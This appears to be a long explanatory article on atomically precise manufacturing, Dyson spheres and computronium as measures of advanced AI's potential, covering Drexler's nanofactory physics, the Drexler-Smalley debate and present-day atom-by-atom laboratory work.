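# Atomically precise manufacturing, Dyson spheres and computronium as measures of what advanced AI could do

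## The three technologies and how they came to be linked with AI

Atomically precise manufacturing, Dyson spheres and computronium are hypothetical technologies for making things, collecting energy and computing, respectively. Each would do its job far better than any existing machine, and all three appear in forecasts of what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would do. Physicists, engineers and computer scientists developed the ideas between the late 1950s and the 1990s, before forecasters applied them to AI and mostly for reasons unrelated to it.

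### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way to make large products with a specified atomic structure, using machines that guide molecules to chosen bonding sites. Chemists already make molecules with every atom in its place, but they rely on the ingredients drifting in solution until they meet. In APM, a machine would carry a reactive molecule to its site and bring it into contact there, a process called mechanosynthesis. A nanofactory would run many such machines in parallel to make products large enough to see.

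Histories of the idea usually begin with the physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the American Physical Society at Caltech on 29 December 1959. Caltech's magazine printed the talk two months later as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). In the extracts on the Japanese National Institute for Materials Science's page *Richard Feynman's Talk at Caltech in 1959*, he describes a field where "an enormous amount can be done in principle". His influence is easy to overstate. Donald Eigler points out in *Feynman's Vision* that Feynman rarely returned to the subject and that the lecture became famous only in the 1990s.

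The detailed proposal came from the American engineer Eric Drexler. He published a paper on molecular engineering in 1981, starting from the design of proteins, and then two books that readers often confuse. *Engines of Creation* (1986) was a popular work about "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. *Nanosystems* (1992) was a technical work that analysed a nanofactory, a machine of desktop size or larger, fed with simple molecules of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Objections to free-roaming assemblers may not apply to the nanofactory. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) treats the two designs separately, partly because Drexler himself regards the earlier analysis as more uncertain.

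### Dyson spheres

A Dyson sphere is any structure that captures most of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in his 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. A civilisation that used all its star's light would hide the star and glow in the infrared instead, so Dyson argued that astronomers should look for that glow. An industry that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes a trillion times larger in roughly 3,000 years, a short time compared with the life of a star. Dyson therefore reasoned that any civilisation old enough for us to notice should have reached the limits of matter and energy in its planetary system long ago. He added that he was describing what may have happened elsewhere and made no prediction about our own system.

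Dyson's paper mentions a spherical shell, which many readers pictured as solid. He corrected them the same year, calling a solid shell "mechanically impossible" and saying he had meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit, as Wright recounts in the review *Dyson Spheres* (2020). This arrangement is now called a Dyson swarm. Dyson credited the original idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937).

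The name "Dyson sphere" seems to have come from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by the energy they command. A Type II civilisation on his scale uses the whole output of its star. Wright finds no earlier use of the name in the literature. Astronomers still work with both men's ideas. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) includes Kardashev's scale and star-sized structures in its catalogue of what alien technology might look like from a distance.

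### Computronium

Computronium is matter arranged to do as much computing as physics allows within a stated limit on mass, energy or time. The definition must include the limit because the arrangement that computes fastest per kilogram may not be the one that does the most computing per joule.

The word "computronium" was in print by 17 February 1990, when Science News published the feature *Computronium* (1990), subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates". The usual account, that Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coined it in 1991, therefore has at least the date wrong. Who used the word first is unclear. The 1991 date may belong to a different phrase, "programmable matter", which Sophia Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, says Margolus and Toffoli coined that year to describe their CAM-8 machine. CAM-8 ran cellular automata, which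 are grids of cells that all update by the same simple rule, each according to the state of its neighbours. With a suitable rule, the grid can imitate a gas, a fluid or a growing crystal. Toffoli's CV, Boston University's *Toffoli vita* (2021), dates the work on CAM-8 to 1987–1993.

Margolus's papers show the step from matter that imitates to matter that computes as well as possible. In *CAM-8*, Margolus (1993) claimed that only machines laid out the way physics is, with each part acting on its neighbours, can reach the greatest density of computing that physics allows. Signals travel at a finite speed, so parts that exchange data quickly have to sit close together. Five years later, in *Crystalline Computation* (Margolus, 1998), he expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. If the elements were molecular in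 size, he wrote, a small chunk of this "computeronium" (his spelling) would exceed all the world's computers of the day combined. By November 1998, futurists were using the word in its present sense. A member of the Extropians mailing list asked Leitl (1998) whether he had coined the term for optimised computing matter, and Leitl answered by quoting Margolus.

### How the three fit together

Forecasters usually connect these ideas in sequence. Atomically precise manufacturing makes machinery cheap, including machinery that copies itself. The copies build solar collectors around a star, and the collectors power an enormous amount of computing.

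Drexler argued that a nanofactory could quickly make more nanofactories, and Open Philanthropy's list of capabilities from *Nanosystems* includes a production system that doubles its own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which a half-built swarm already gathers energy, some of which goes into making more of the swarm. Robert Bradbury proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested Dyson spheres that would use a star's light for computation, which Wright also describes. Margolus first set out the physical limits behind his "computeronium" in a 1992 book on nanotechnology.

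Atomically precise manufacturing keeps appearing in arguments about Dyson spheres because self-copying machines could multiply much faster than the industrial growth Dyson assumed. A trillionfold expansion takes about forty doublings. At Dyson's 1 per cent a year, each doubling takes about 70 years, and all forty take some 2,800 years. If the machines doubled every 10,000 seconds, forty doublings would take less than five days. A Dyson swarm still could not be built in five days, because the machines would need ore, power and somewhere to shed their heat. Dyson estimated that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would require 800 years of the Sun's entire output, and faster copying would not reduce that requirement.

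The three technologies are less dependent on one another than they seem, however. Ordinary factories run by robots might make a Dyson swarm's collectors. A star's power has uses other than computing, and a fist-sized lump of computronium would not need a star to power it. So someone who doubts that nanofactories will ever work still has to consider Dyson swarms separately.

### What "possible" can mean

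People who call these machines possible may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that no known law of physics forbids the machine. A stronger claim is that someone has a detailed design, with the parts specified and the forces, heat and error rates calculated, that should work if built. The strongest is that engineers can reach the machine from today's tools, with each generation of equipment good enough to make the next.

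The dispute about APM shows how much these can differ. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of it feasible in principle, although the foundation found no scientific consensus even on that. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined the design in Drexler's book. It identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations but declined to rely on them, because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the efficiency that such systems would achieve. As for the route, the physicist Richard Jones favoured starting with soft machines made of biological molecules. He could not see how anyone would get from those to Drexler's hard, dry ones, though he could not rule that out on specific technical grounds.

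The gap is different for Dyson spheres. A swarm of satellites would break no physical law, but Dyson's 1960 paper only estimates the mass and energy involved and doesn't include a design for a collector. Computronium is defined in terms of what physics allows, so physics can hardly rule it out, but an engineer who knows the physical limit on computation still knows almost nothing about what material would come near it.

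### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering uses known physics to show that a machine could work before anyone can build it. *Nanosystems* is an example. The Academy's committee found Drexler hard to evaluate partly because this work neither seeks new knowledge, as scientists do, nor designs things that can be built fairly soon, as engineers mostly do.

It has had real successes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, picks out two. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, showed that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel needs. His equation is short:

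Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ its mass with and without fuel. To escape the Earth, a rocket needs about 11.2 km/s. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 km/s. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the ascent, the rocket must then weigh about 13 times as much full as empty, which is difficult but not absurd. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, which is generous for gunpowder, the ratio rises to about 270. Tsiolkovsky could therefore choose liquid fuel over gunpowder by calculation, 41 years before any rocket reached space.

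The other case is Arthur C. Clarke's plan for worldwide communication. Three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, would relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe. Epoch AI estimates that he was about 19 years ahead of practice. A more recent study, by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, is much closer to Dyson spheres. They took a 1980s design for a self-replicating space probe and added a procedure for dismantling planets. They concluded, though no one can yet check this, that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe.

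Tsiolkovsky and Clarke should raise confidence in Drexler less than one might think. Epoch AI admits to choosing examples that suit its case, and says the record might look far worse if the failed attempts were visible. They mostly aren't, because historians look for whoever foresaw a machine that worked, but nobody looks for the person who predicted one that never arrived. If that person is still alive, he can also say that the machine is only late. We can therefore count the successes without knowing how many people tried. Two successes would be an excellent record if there were four attempts, but a poor one if there were four hundred. The known delays are also biased toward short ones, since an idea that needs three centuries cannot yet be on a list of successes.

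Tsiolkovsky's conclusion depended on one equation and an exhaust speed that chemists could estimate, whereas the case for a nanofactory depends on the error rates and speeds of machines that no one has ever run. Epoch AI replies that futurists' forecasts have held up better than their reputation suggests, and that it is easier to show that a plausible route exists than to predict when someone will complete it. I have no objection to this as a defence of the method, but it doesn't help to predict dates, and the forecasts that involve AI are largely about dates.

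### The argument from AI

The systems at the centre of those forecasts are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. The chatbots and software agents now in use started as text predictors of this kind. Their developers then trained them further, partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as producing a correct proof or code that passes a test.

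Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance if it did ordinary office work very cheaply and in vast quantity.

A passage by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which Epoch AI quotes, shows how the machines enter the story. She expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to invent things radically faster than people could, and within a year or two to have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Spelled out in full, the case for expecting APM, Dyson spheres and computronium from the successors of today's language models needs three premises:

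1. Physics permits these technologies.
2. What is missing is chiefly research and design work, which capable AI could supply fast.
3. Systems that began as text predictors can become that capable.

Epoch AI sees the least work on the premise about research and design, and it wants people to estimate the difficulty of each technology separately. The word "chiefly" in that premise matters a great deal. A million tireless chemists would bring a nanofactory closer if the main obstacle were finding a better design, but if it took ten thousand slow experiments, each determining what to try next, most of those chemists would be waiting to use the microscope. The main obstacle may well differ between a nanofactory, where the unknowns are chemical, and a Dyson swarm, where someone has to move a planet's worth of material.

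The premises can also fail separately. If text predictors never become able to do the research, some other kind of AI might still do it. If physics rules out Drexler's factory, no superintelligence could build it.

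## Atomically precise manufacturing: the design and the physics

People often confuse Drexler's factory with things that already exist. Much of the confusion comes from the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler popularised in the 1980s as a name for his own proposal. The US government's research programme uses it for any control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre, roughly the length of six carbon bonds). Carbon nanotubes fit that definition but are not APM. Open Philanthropy also excludes folded DNA and the microscopes that push single atoms around from APM, because none of these lets anyone program the manufacture of an object large enough to hold.

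Chip factories come closer to atomic precision. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that the gates of the best commercial transistors are less than a hundred atoms across and that chipmakers can add material in layers one atom thick. But chipmakers use light to pattern chips, and they don't control where each atom settles within a line of the pattern, so two neighbouring transistors do the same job without matching atom for atom.

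Chemists make exact molecules, trillions at a time, by choosing ingredients that react more readily at one site than at another. But if a molecule has two identical sites, chemists have no general way to pick the left-hand one in ordinary solution chemistry. Long syntheses also lose material. With a 99 per cent yield at each step, 37 per cent of the product remains after a hundred steps and 0.004 per cent after a thousand.

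The closest analogue of the nanofactory is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It reads a strand of messenger RNA and joins amino acids, molecules of ten to twenty-five atoms, in the order the strand specifies. This makes it programmable, but it depends on amino acids drifting in, uses only about twenty kinds of them, and produces a floppy chain that must then fold into shape. Drexler proposes using conveyors to deliver the molecules and building a stiff solid instead.

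### Inside a nanofactory

*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which he wrote under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The factory in the book is a dry, sealed box of fixed machinery, more like a car plant than a swarm of robots.

*What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers who hope to build one, suggests natural gas, propane or acetylene as feedstock, with small amounts of other compounds to supply oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. The feedstock has to be extremely pure, because a stray molecule inside the factory could react with almost anything. *Nanosystems* therefore places a series of sorting devices at the entrance, each with pockets that bind one kind of molecule on the outside and release it on the inside. If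 a single stage let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, five independent stages would let through one in 10¹⁵.

The machinery inside fixes each molecule to a stiff tip and turns it into a highly reactive fragment. This fragment would react with the first thing it touched in a flask, but on the tip in a vacuum it touches only what the machine brings to it.

A drawing by Drexler in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, shows how one of these tools would deposit carbon. The tip carries a carbon fragment whose exposed end can react with almost no energy barrier. The machine inserts that end into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The fragment is now attached to the workpiece but still held to the tip by a double bond. A quarter turn breaks one half of that bond, because that half exists only while the atoms on either side stay aligned.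 A pull then breaks the other half, leaving the carbon on the workpiece, and the tip goes back for recharging.

Mechanical force can also replace heat in driving a reaction. A force of one nanonewton acting over 0.1 nm does 10⁻¹⁹ joules of work, about 24 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. If all that work went into lowering the reaction's energy barrier, the reaction would run tens of billions of times faster. Drexler points out that two molecules pressed together in the right orientation vibrate against each other more than 10¹² times a second, so a contact lasting a millionth of a second gives them at least a million chances to react.

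Two kinds of machinery would do the positioning. Steps that never vary would use a belt carrying tips and another carrying workpieces, which would meet at the same point every time. Irregular jobs would need computer-controlled arms, which are slower but can move to any point within their range.

To turn small parts into large ones, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) uses "convergent assembly", in which each stage joins the products of the stage before. If every stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, thirty stages increase the width from a nanometre to about a metre. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagines millions of assembly lines running in parallel, with spare small lines feeding each larger one so that no single breakdown stops production.

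A factory like this could copy itself even though none of its machines could do so alone. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a population of specialised devices that together make all their own parts. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler says the popular fear of runaway "grey goo" has nothing to do with this kind of machinery. Open Philanthropy itself is concerned that people could deliberately use such machinery to develop new weapons and mass-produce them cheaply.

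### Holding a molecule still

Everything in this design depends on the tip reaching the right atom. At room temperature all matter jiggles, and a very small arm jiggles enough to matter. The simplest model treats the arm as a spring of stiffness kₛ, meaning the sideways force per metre of displacement. In each direction that the spring can move, heat gives it an average energy of ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A displacement of σ stores ½kₛσ². Setting the two equal gives the typical thermal displacement:

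σ = √(kT/kₛ)

At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so thermal motion displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) by about 0.02 nm. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are roughly 0.25 nm apart, so a tip that stays within 0.1 nm of its target should usually reach the right site.

Even with a fivefold margin, errors add up over many operations. If the displacements follow a bell curve, the tip strays beyond 0.1 nm along a given direction about once in a million tries. A part that took a million operations would then be free of errors only about two times in five. Raising the stiffness to 27 N/m cuts the rate to about one in 10¹⁵, which matches the error rate that, according to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler anticipated for mature systems. Lowering it to 1 N/m raises the rate to about one in eight. The model is crude, since it ignores the forces between the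 tip and the surface and counts every displacement beyond 0.1 nm as an error, but it shows how sharply reliability depends on stiffness.

The stiffness an arm needs in turn limits how small it can be. If an arm bends like a post, its stiffness is proportional to the fourth power of its thickness and inversely proportional to the cube of its length, so shrinking it tenfold in every dimension makes it a tenth as stiff. A solid diamond post 100 nm long has to be about 16 nm thick to reach a stiffness of 10 N/m. It would contain about 3.5 million atoms, close to the four million that Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, gives for the arm in Drexler's book.

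The same post in protein, which is several hundred times less stiff than diamond, would wander by almost 0.4 nm, more than the distance between neighbouring sites. Drexler accepts this limit. He told Open Philanthropy that an early machine made of biological molecules might place building blocks to within about a nanometre but would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately. Cooling the post to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, only halves the wandering, because σ falls with the square root of temperature.

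Quantum uncertainty matters less than heat here. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) gives the stiffness of a single bond between two carbon atoms as 440 N/m. At that stiffness, the quantum uncertainty in a bonded carbon atom's position is about 0.004 nm, a small fraction of the bond's length.

### Why smaller machines get through more work

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of claimed capabilities. Each device should carry out more than a million bonding operations a second, and a factory should assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds. The strength listed for the products is a billion times too high, which Drexler told Open Philanthropy was a misprint.

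Small size makes a rate of a million operations a second more plausible. A one-metre arm whose tip moves at one metre a second completes a stroke in about a second. An arm a million times smaller, with its tip moving at the same speed, completes about a million strokes a second because each stroke is a million times shorter.

The small arm can keep up that speed without breaking. Reversing a moving part takes a force equal to its mass times its acceleration. For a part of size L moving at speed v, mass is proportional to L³ and acceleration to v²/L, so the force is proportional to L²v². The cross-section that bears the force is proportional to L², so the stress is proportional to v² and doesn't depend on size. Drexler argues in Baum that output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor as the frequency, since each machine handles material in proportion to its own mass on every stroke.

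These numbers lead to the best-known claim about nanofactories, that one could produce roughly its own mass in an hour. An arm of four million atoms that added a million atoms a second would handle its own mass in four seconds. Most of a factory would be housing, conveyors, computers, power supply and coolant plumbing, but if the arms made up only a nine-hundredth of its mass, it would still produce its own mass in an hour.

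Drexler's 2015 estimate was faster. He calculated that a device could perform 100 million reactions a second with building blocks 1 nm apart on a conveyor moving at 10 cm/s. Even after cutting that rate by a factor of 100 to allow for everything else, he concluded in a conversation with Open Philanthropy that a nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory a metre across in about 1,000 seconds.

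Living cells offer a check on the principle. A bacterial ribosome adds only about 20 amino acids a second, but it weighs about as much as 23,000 of them, so it processes its own weight in about 19 minutes. Some bacteria double in about that time, so Drexler's figure of an hour is not unusually fast for growth. But no dry machine has ever made a new covalent bond every microsecond without wearing out or jamming.

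Rintamaki doubts that the first such arm could work faster than the laboratory microscopes that now move atoms. In a note on the review, Mark Friedenbach replies that those microscopes are slow because of their large mechanical drives, which a nanoscale arm would not have. The scaling argument supports Friedenbach, but it does not cover how long each reaction takes.

Heat is a firmer limit. The energy of a carbon-carbon bond is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and a kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A factory that wasted one bond's worth of energy on every atom would give off 25 million joules of heat per kilogram of product. Spread over an hour, that is 7 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric heaters. Over Drexler's 1,000 seconds, it is 25 kilowatts. *Nanosystems* claims that internal cooling could remove far more heat than this, and Drexler's estimate applies "given adequate energy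 inputs and cooling".

### The argument from biology

Many people who find the engineering hard to judge are persuaded by the simpler argument that cells already do something like this. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and they can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes make any protein that their genetic instructions specify. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* adds that some of these proteins are enzymes, which help build other materials such as wood and bone.

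The second half of the argument is that evolution has explored only a small part of what matter can do. Evolution is slow. In a population of 100,000, a new mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent, which is a large advantage, has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and when it does, this takes 768 generations on average. Evolution also rarely produces changes that are useful only in combination. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five.

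In the giraffe, for example, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops round the main artery near the heart and comes back up, some fifteen feet in total, because it is inherited from fish, in which the route was direct. An engineer would reroute it, but evolution would need several simultaneous changes, none helpful alone.

Proteins may be a compromise of this kind. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than a carbon-carbon bond. That makes proteins easy to modify, since they usually still work after a small mutation, but it also makes them soft. A designer who was not limited to small mutations could choose something stiffer.

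*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* cites Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell to show how much room for improvement might be left. The cell is a diamond or sapphire tank one micrometre wide that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he calculated it could bear. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. The supplement says that his exact design might well fail and that nobody knows how to make it. Like much of the literature on APM, the design describes the product in far more detail than the manufacturing process.

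Biology provides nearly conclusive evidence that soft molecular machines can work in water. Living cells contain programmable machinery that copies itself from simple ingredients, so no law of nature forbids it, and there is good reason to expect that engineers could improve on particular parts.

Living cells are much weaker evidence for stiff machines in a vacuum, because cells depend on water. Random motion in water carries molecules to every site and turns them until they fit, so a cell needs no conveyors. Water also helps proteins fold. The weak bonds that make proteins soft let a badly placed part fall off, so many mistakes correct themselves. A dry factory would need mechanical substitutes for all of this. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that developers should keep the benefits of solvents for as long as they can, because replacing them would be very complicated.

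The account of evolution's limits also doesn't show that dry machines would work. It explains why no animal has diamond gears even if such gears would work, but animals would also lack them if the gears could never work. The case for dry machines therefore has to rest on calculation and experiment.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* nevertheless calls it "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce tiny actuators that manipulate individual atoms. The examples of wood and bone don't support so strong a claim. Enzymes do hold molecules precisely, but the molecules drift to them through water and are held in a snug pocket whose walls are a few atoms away. A protein arm reaching across a gap would wobble as calculated above. Biology makes the first soft machines on the protein route plausible, but Jones could not see how to get from those to hard ones.

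### Fingers, water and the Drexler-Smalley debate

The most famous criticism of APM came from the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. His 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", opens with the question of how soon the world will see Drexler's robots and the answer "never".

Smalley had two objections. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control the target atom and all the atoms around it, which would take perhaps ten manipulators. Because manipulators are also made of atoms, there would be no room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the manipulator and not come off.

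Drexler replied that no proposal of his contained such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and most of the atoms in a molecule need no separate control because their bonds hold them in place. Enzymes also work without fingers. To overcome stickiness, a tool has to hold what it carries less strongly than the workpiece does, or else break the bond deliberately, as the twist and pull in Drexler's drawing would. Rintamaki also reports that Drexler cited laboratory work in which researchers had picked up atoms and put them down.

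Drexler had the stronger argument about the fingers. Smalley in effect conceded this when he congratulated Drexler for agreeing that "Smalley fingers" were impossible. He then wrote that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but only in water, and that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel or aluminium. He concluded that an assembler working in water could never build a computer, and that one working without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody had. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented the remark about enzymes as a concession, although Smalley meant it as part of this objection.

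Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was too strong. As Drexler pointed out, chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without it, some by reacting hot gases on a surface. In a 2004 letter, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but none who would endorse the premise about water.

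Smalley's last letter contained a better objection. Two molecules can come together in many ways, and the atoms in both must move along a particular path for the right bond to form. Pushing the molecules together controls only a few of those movements. Smalley agreed that a reaction would follow, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that the reactions that work reliably under mechanical control made up "a very, very short list". Drexler answered that a designer can change the tool, the angle or the neighbouring groups, and give up on any target for which nothing works.

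Drexler is right that a factory doesn't need every reaction, only enough to make useful parts and more of its own tools, but this leaves open how many dependable reactions exist and whether they include a self-sufficient set. The Nanofactory Collaboration's best evidence is a three-year computational study, finished in 2007, which analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tips. According to its calculations, these could build diamond, graphene and all nine tips, including the steps that recharge them. The study also checked for plausible unwanted reactions. This is the right kind of answer to Smalley, but it depends on how well computers can simulate chemistry, and nobody has run the set of reactions in a laboratory.

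By the end of the exchange, Smalley had accused Drexler of living in a "pretend world", and each man had accused the other of damaging the field. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed said the debate had settled whether APM is feasible. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won. Drexler did win the arguments about fingers and water, but Smalley's final question was about chemistry, and nobody can derive a list of working reactions from general principles.

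### Surfaces, friction and errors

Even if each reaction works, the half-built part might change shape before the next one. Atoms at a fresh crystal surface lack neighbours on one side, so some of their bonds have nothing to attach to. These atoms often shift and pair up with one another, which is called surface reconstruction. Rintamaki hoped to run experiments on a silicon surface known as Si(111)-7x7. The "7x7" means that the rearranged surface's pattern repeats every seven atomic spacings, instead of every one as it would if the atoms had stayed in place.

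Nanomachines would be especially vulnerable because so much of each part is surface. A planetary gear in Drexler's style contains about 3,500 atoms. In a solid diamond cube of that many atoms, roughly a fifth are in the outermost layer, and a gear with internal gaps exposes more. The usual remedy is to cap every loose bond with hydrogen, which keeps a diamond surface stable. One tool would then remove a single hydrogen atom to open a site, and another would fill it. This multiplies the number of operations, and someone has to check for each new shape that the brief exposure does no harm. *Nanosystems* covers surface stability under the heading of damage and devotes a large part of its chapter on mechanosynthesis to diamond.

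Oil can't lubricate bearings at this scale because its molecules are as big as the gap they would fill, so Drexler's bearings run dry, with one smooth ring of atoms turning inside another. The bumps on each surface exert forces on the atoms of the other. If the atoms on both surfaces have the same spacing, they all climb the bumps together and the bearing sticks. The forces largely cancel when the spacings differ, because some atoms are climbing while others descend.

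Cancellation deals with the sticking but leaves a drag that grows with speed, because moving surfaces scatter the vibrations that carry heat. When drag is proportional to speed, the power lost is proportional to the speed squared. Smaller parts also have more surface per kilogram, so halving their size doubles the heat that each kilogram of machinery produces at a given speed. Halving the speed cuts that heat to a quarter, which is why Drexler's conveyors move at centimetres a second. They can run this slowly because the distances are so short.

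Smalley asked how a molecular machine would detect its own mistakes. Drexler pointed to computers, noise margins and spare capacity. A factory could measure finished blocks by pressing probes against them, reject any with the wrong shape, and shut down a broken mill before it spoiled more blocks. Rejecting whole blocks is easier than repairing them, because a misplaced atom in a diamond-like solid is surrounded by strong bonds.

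Even at the target rate of one error in 10¹⁵ operations, with one operation per atom, a kilogram of carbon would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms. The product has to tolerate these errors as well as the bonds that natural radiation inevitably breaks. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's simplest assembler, a device of some 20 million atoms, could tolerate a much higher error rate of one in 10⁸. At that rate, with one operation per atom, it would build a flawless copy about four times in five. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers Jones's concerns about thermal wobble and error correction, but those answers rest on calculations that assume the reactions behave as specified.

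### What the 2006 review concluded

The most official examination of Drexler's calculations was by a National Research Council committee that Congress asked to review the US nanotechnology programme. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), gave the subject four pages. The committee found no specific flaw in the calculations but would not rely on them.

According to the passages that the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, the committee judged that self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, can produce simple materials and devices. It thought the method was unlikely to yield complex objects in large quantities, because the chance of an error somewhere rises with the number of parts. This reasoning supports Drexler's proposal, which relies on guiding the parts mechanically. But a nanofactory also has an immense number of parts, and the committee had found no verifiable experiments from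 which to estimate how often its operations would go wrong.

Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that the Society's report had only two pages on related ideas, relied on a handful of sources and seemed to address the roaming assemblers of Drexler's first book rather than the nanofactory.

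The American committee recommended funding experiments that could test the abstract models. Advocates often cite this recommendation as encouragement, and they agree that the experiments are needed. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list from Freitas and Merkle's circle, states at the start that a great many problems must be solved before the proposal can be shown to be feasible. Eighteen years after the committee reported, Rintamaki found that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* held up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines might prove slower or weaker than the book suggests, but could cite only a handful of relevant experiments.

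## What laboratories can build atom by atom today

Laboratories can bond a few atoms to a chosen spot, but only slowly and in extreme cold. The most advanced results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose papers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle of the Nanofactory Collaboration as co-authors. Its experiments use an unusual version of the microscope that physicists first used in 1989 to arrange single atoms.

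### Moving single atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) has a metal needle that ideally ends in one atom. The operator brings it within about a nanometre of a conducting surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every 0.1 nm the gap widens. As the needle sweeps across the surface, a control system raises and lowers it to keep the current steady. The recorded movements form a map on which single atoms show up as bumps.

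The needle can also push atoms. In 1989 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across cold nickel to spell the company's initials. Xenon barely sticks to metal, so the atoms slid easily. A machine part needs strong bonds, and an atom with strong bonds to its neighbours usually won't slide. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that such an atom has to land in the right place the first time.

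Researchers in that field use hydrogen lithography, a method from the early 1990s. They start with a silicon crystal whose surface is covered in bonded hydrogen, and use current from the needle to knock off selected hydrogen atoms. Each missing hydrogen leaves a dangling bond, a spare bond on a silicon atom that reacts with almost anything. They then let in phosphine, a gas with one phosphorus atom per molecule, which reacts only at the bare spots. Finally, they grow more silicon on top to bury the phosphorus inside the crystal.

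Researchers first placed single phosphorus atoms this way in 2003, and have since made a single-atom transistor and simple components for quantum computers. With a similar gas that carries arsenic, about 97 per cent of attempts put an atom into the crystal. This method is the closest the area has to a working technology, but it controls only where a few foreign atoms go. The gas molecules arrive at random, and the rest of the crystal grows by ordinary means. Schofield and colleagues list speed and the reliability of the needle among the obstacles to larger devices.

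### The inverted microscope

In an ordinary STM, the last few atoms of the needle may be in an unknown arrangement, and they can shift during an experiment. CBN avoids this problem by moving a flat-topped silicon chip over fixed molecules that act as needles. The new structure grows on a patch of the chip at least 5 nm across. The molecules are tall and stand far apart on a silicon wafer facing the chip. When the chip passes over one, current flows through the molecule and produces an image of the chip. Chemists can make these molecules identical, and when one is used up, the operator moves on to another.

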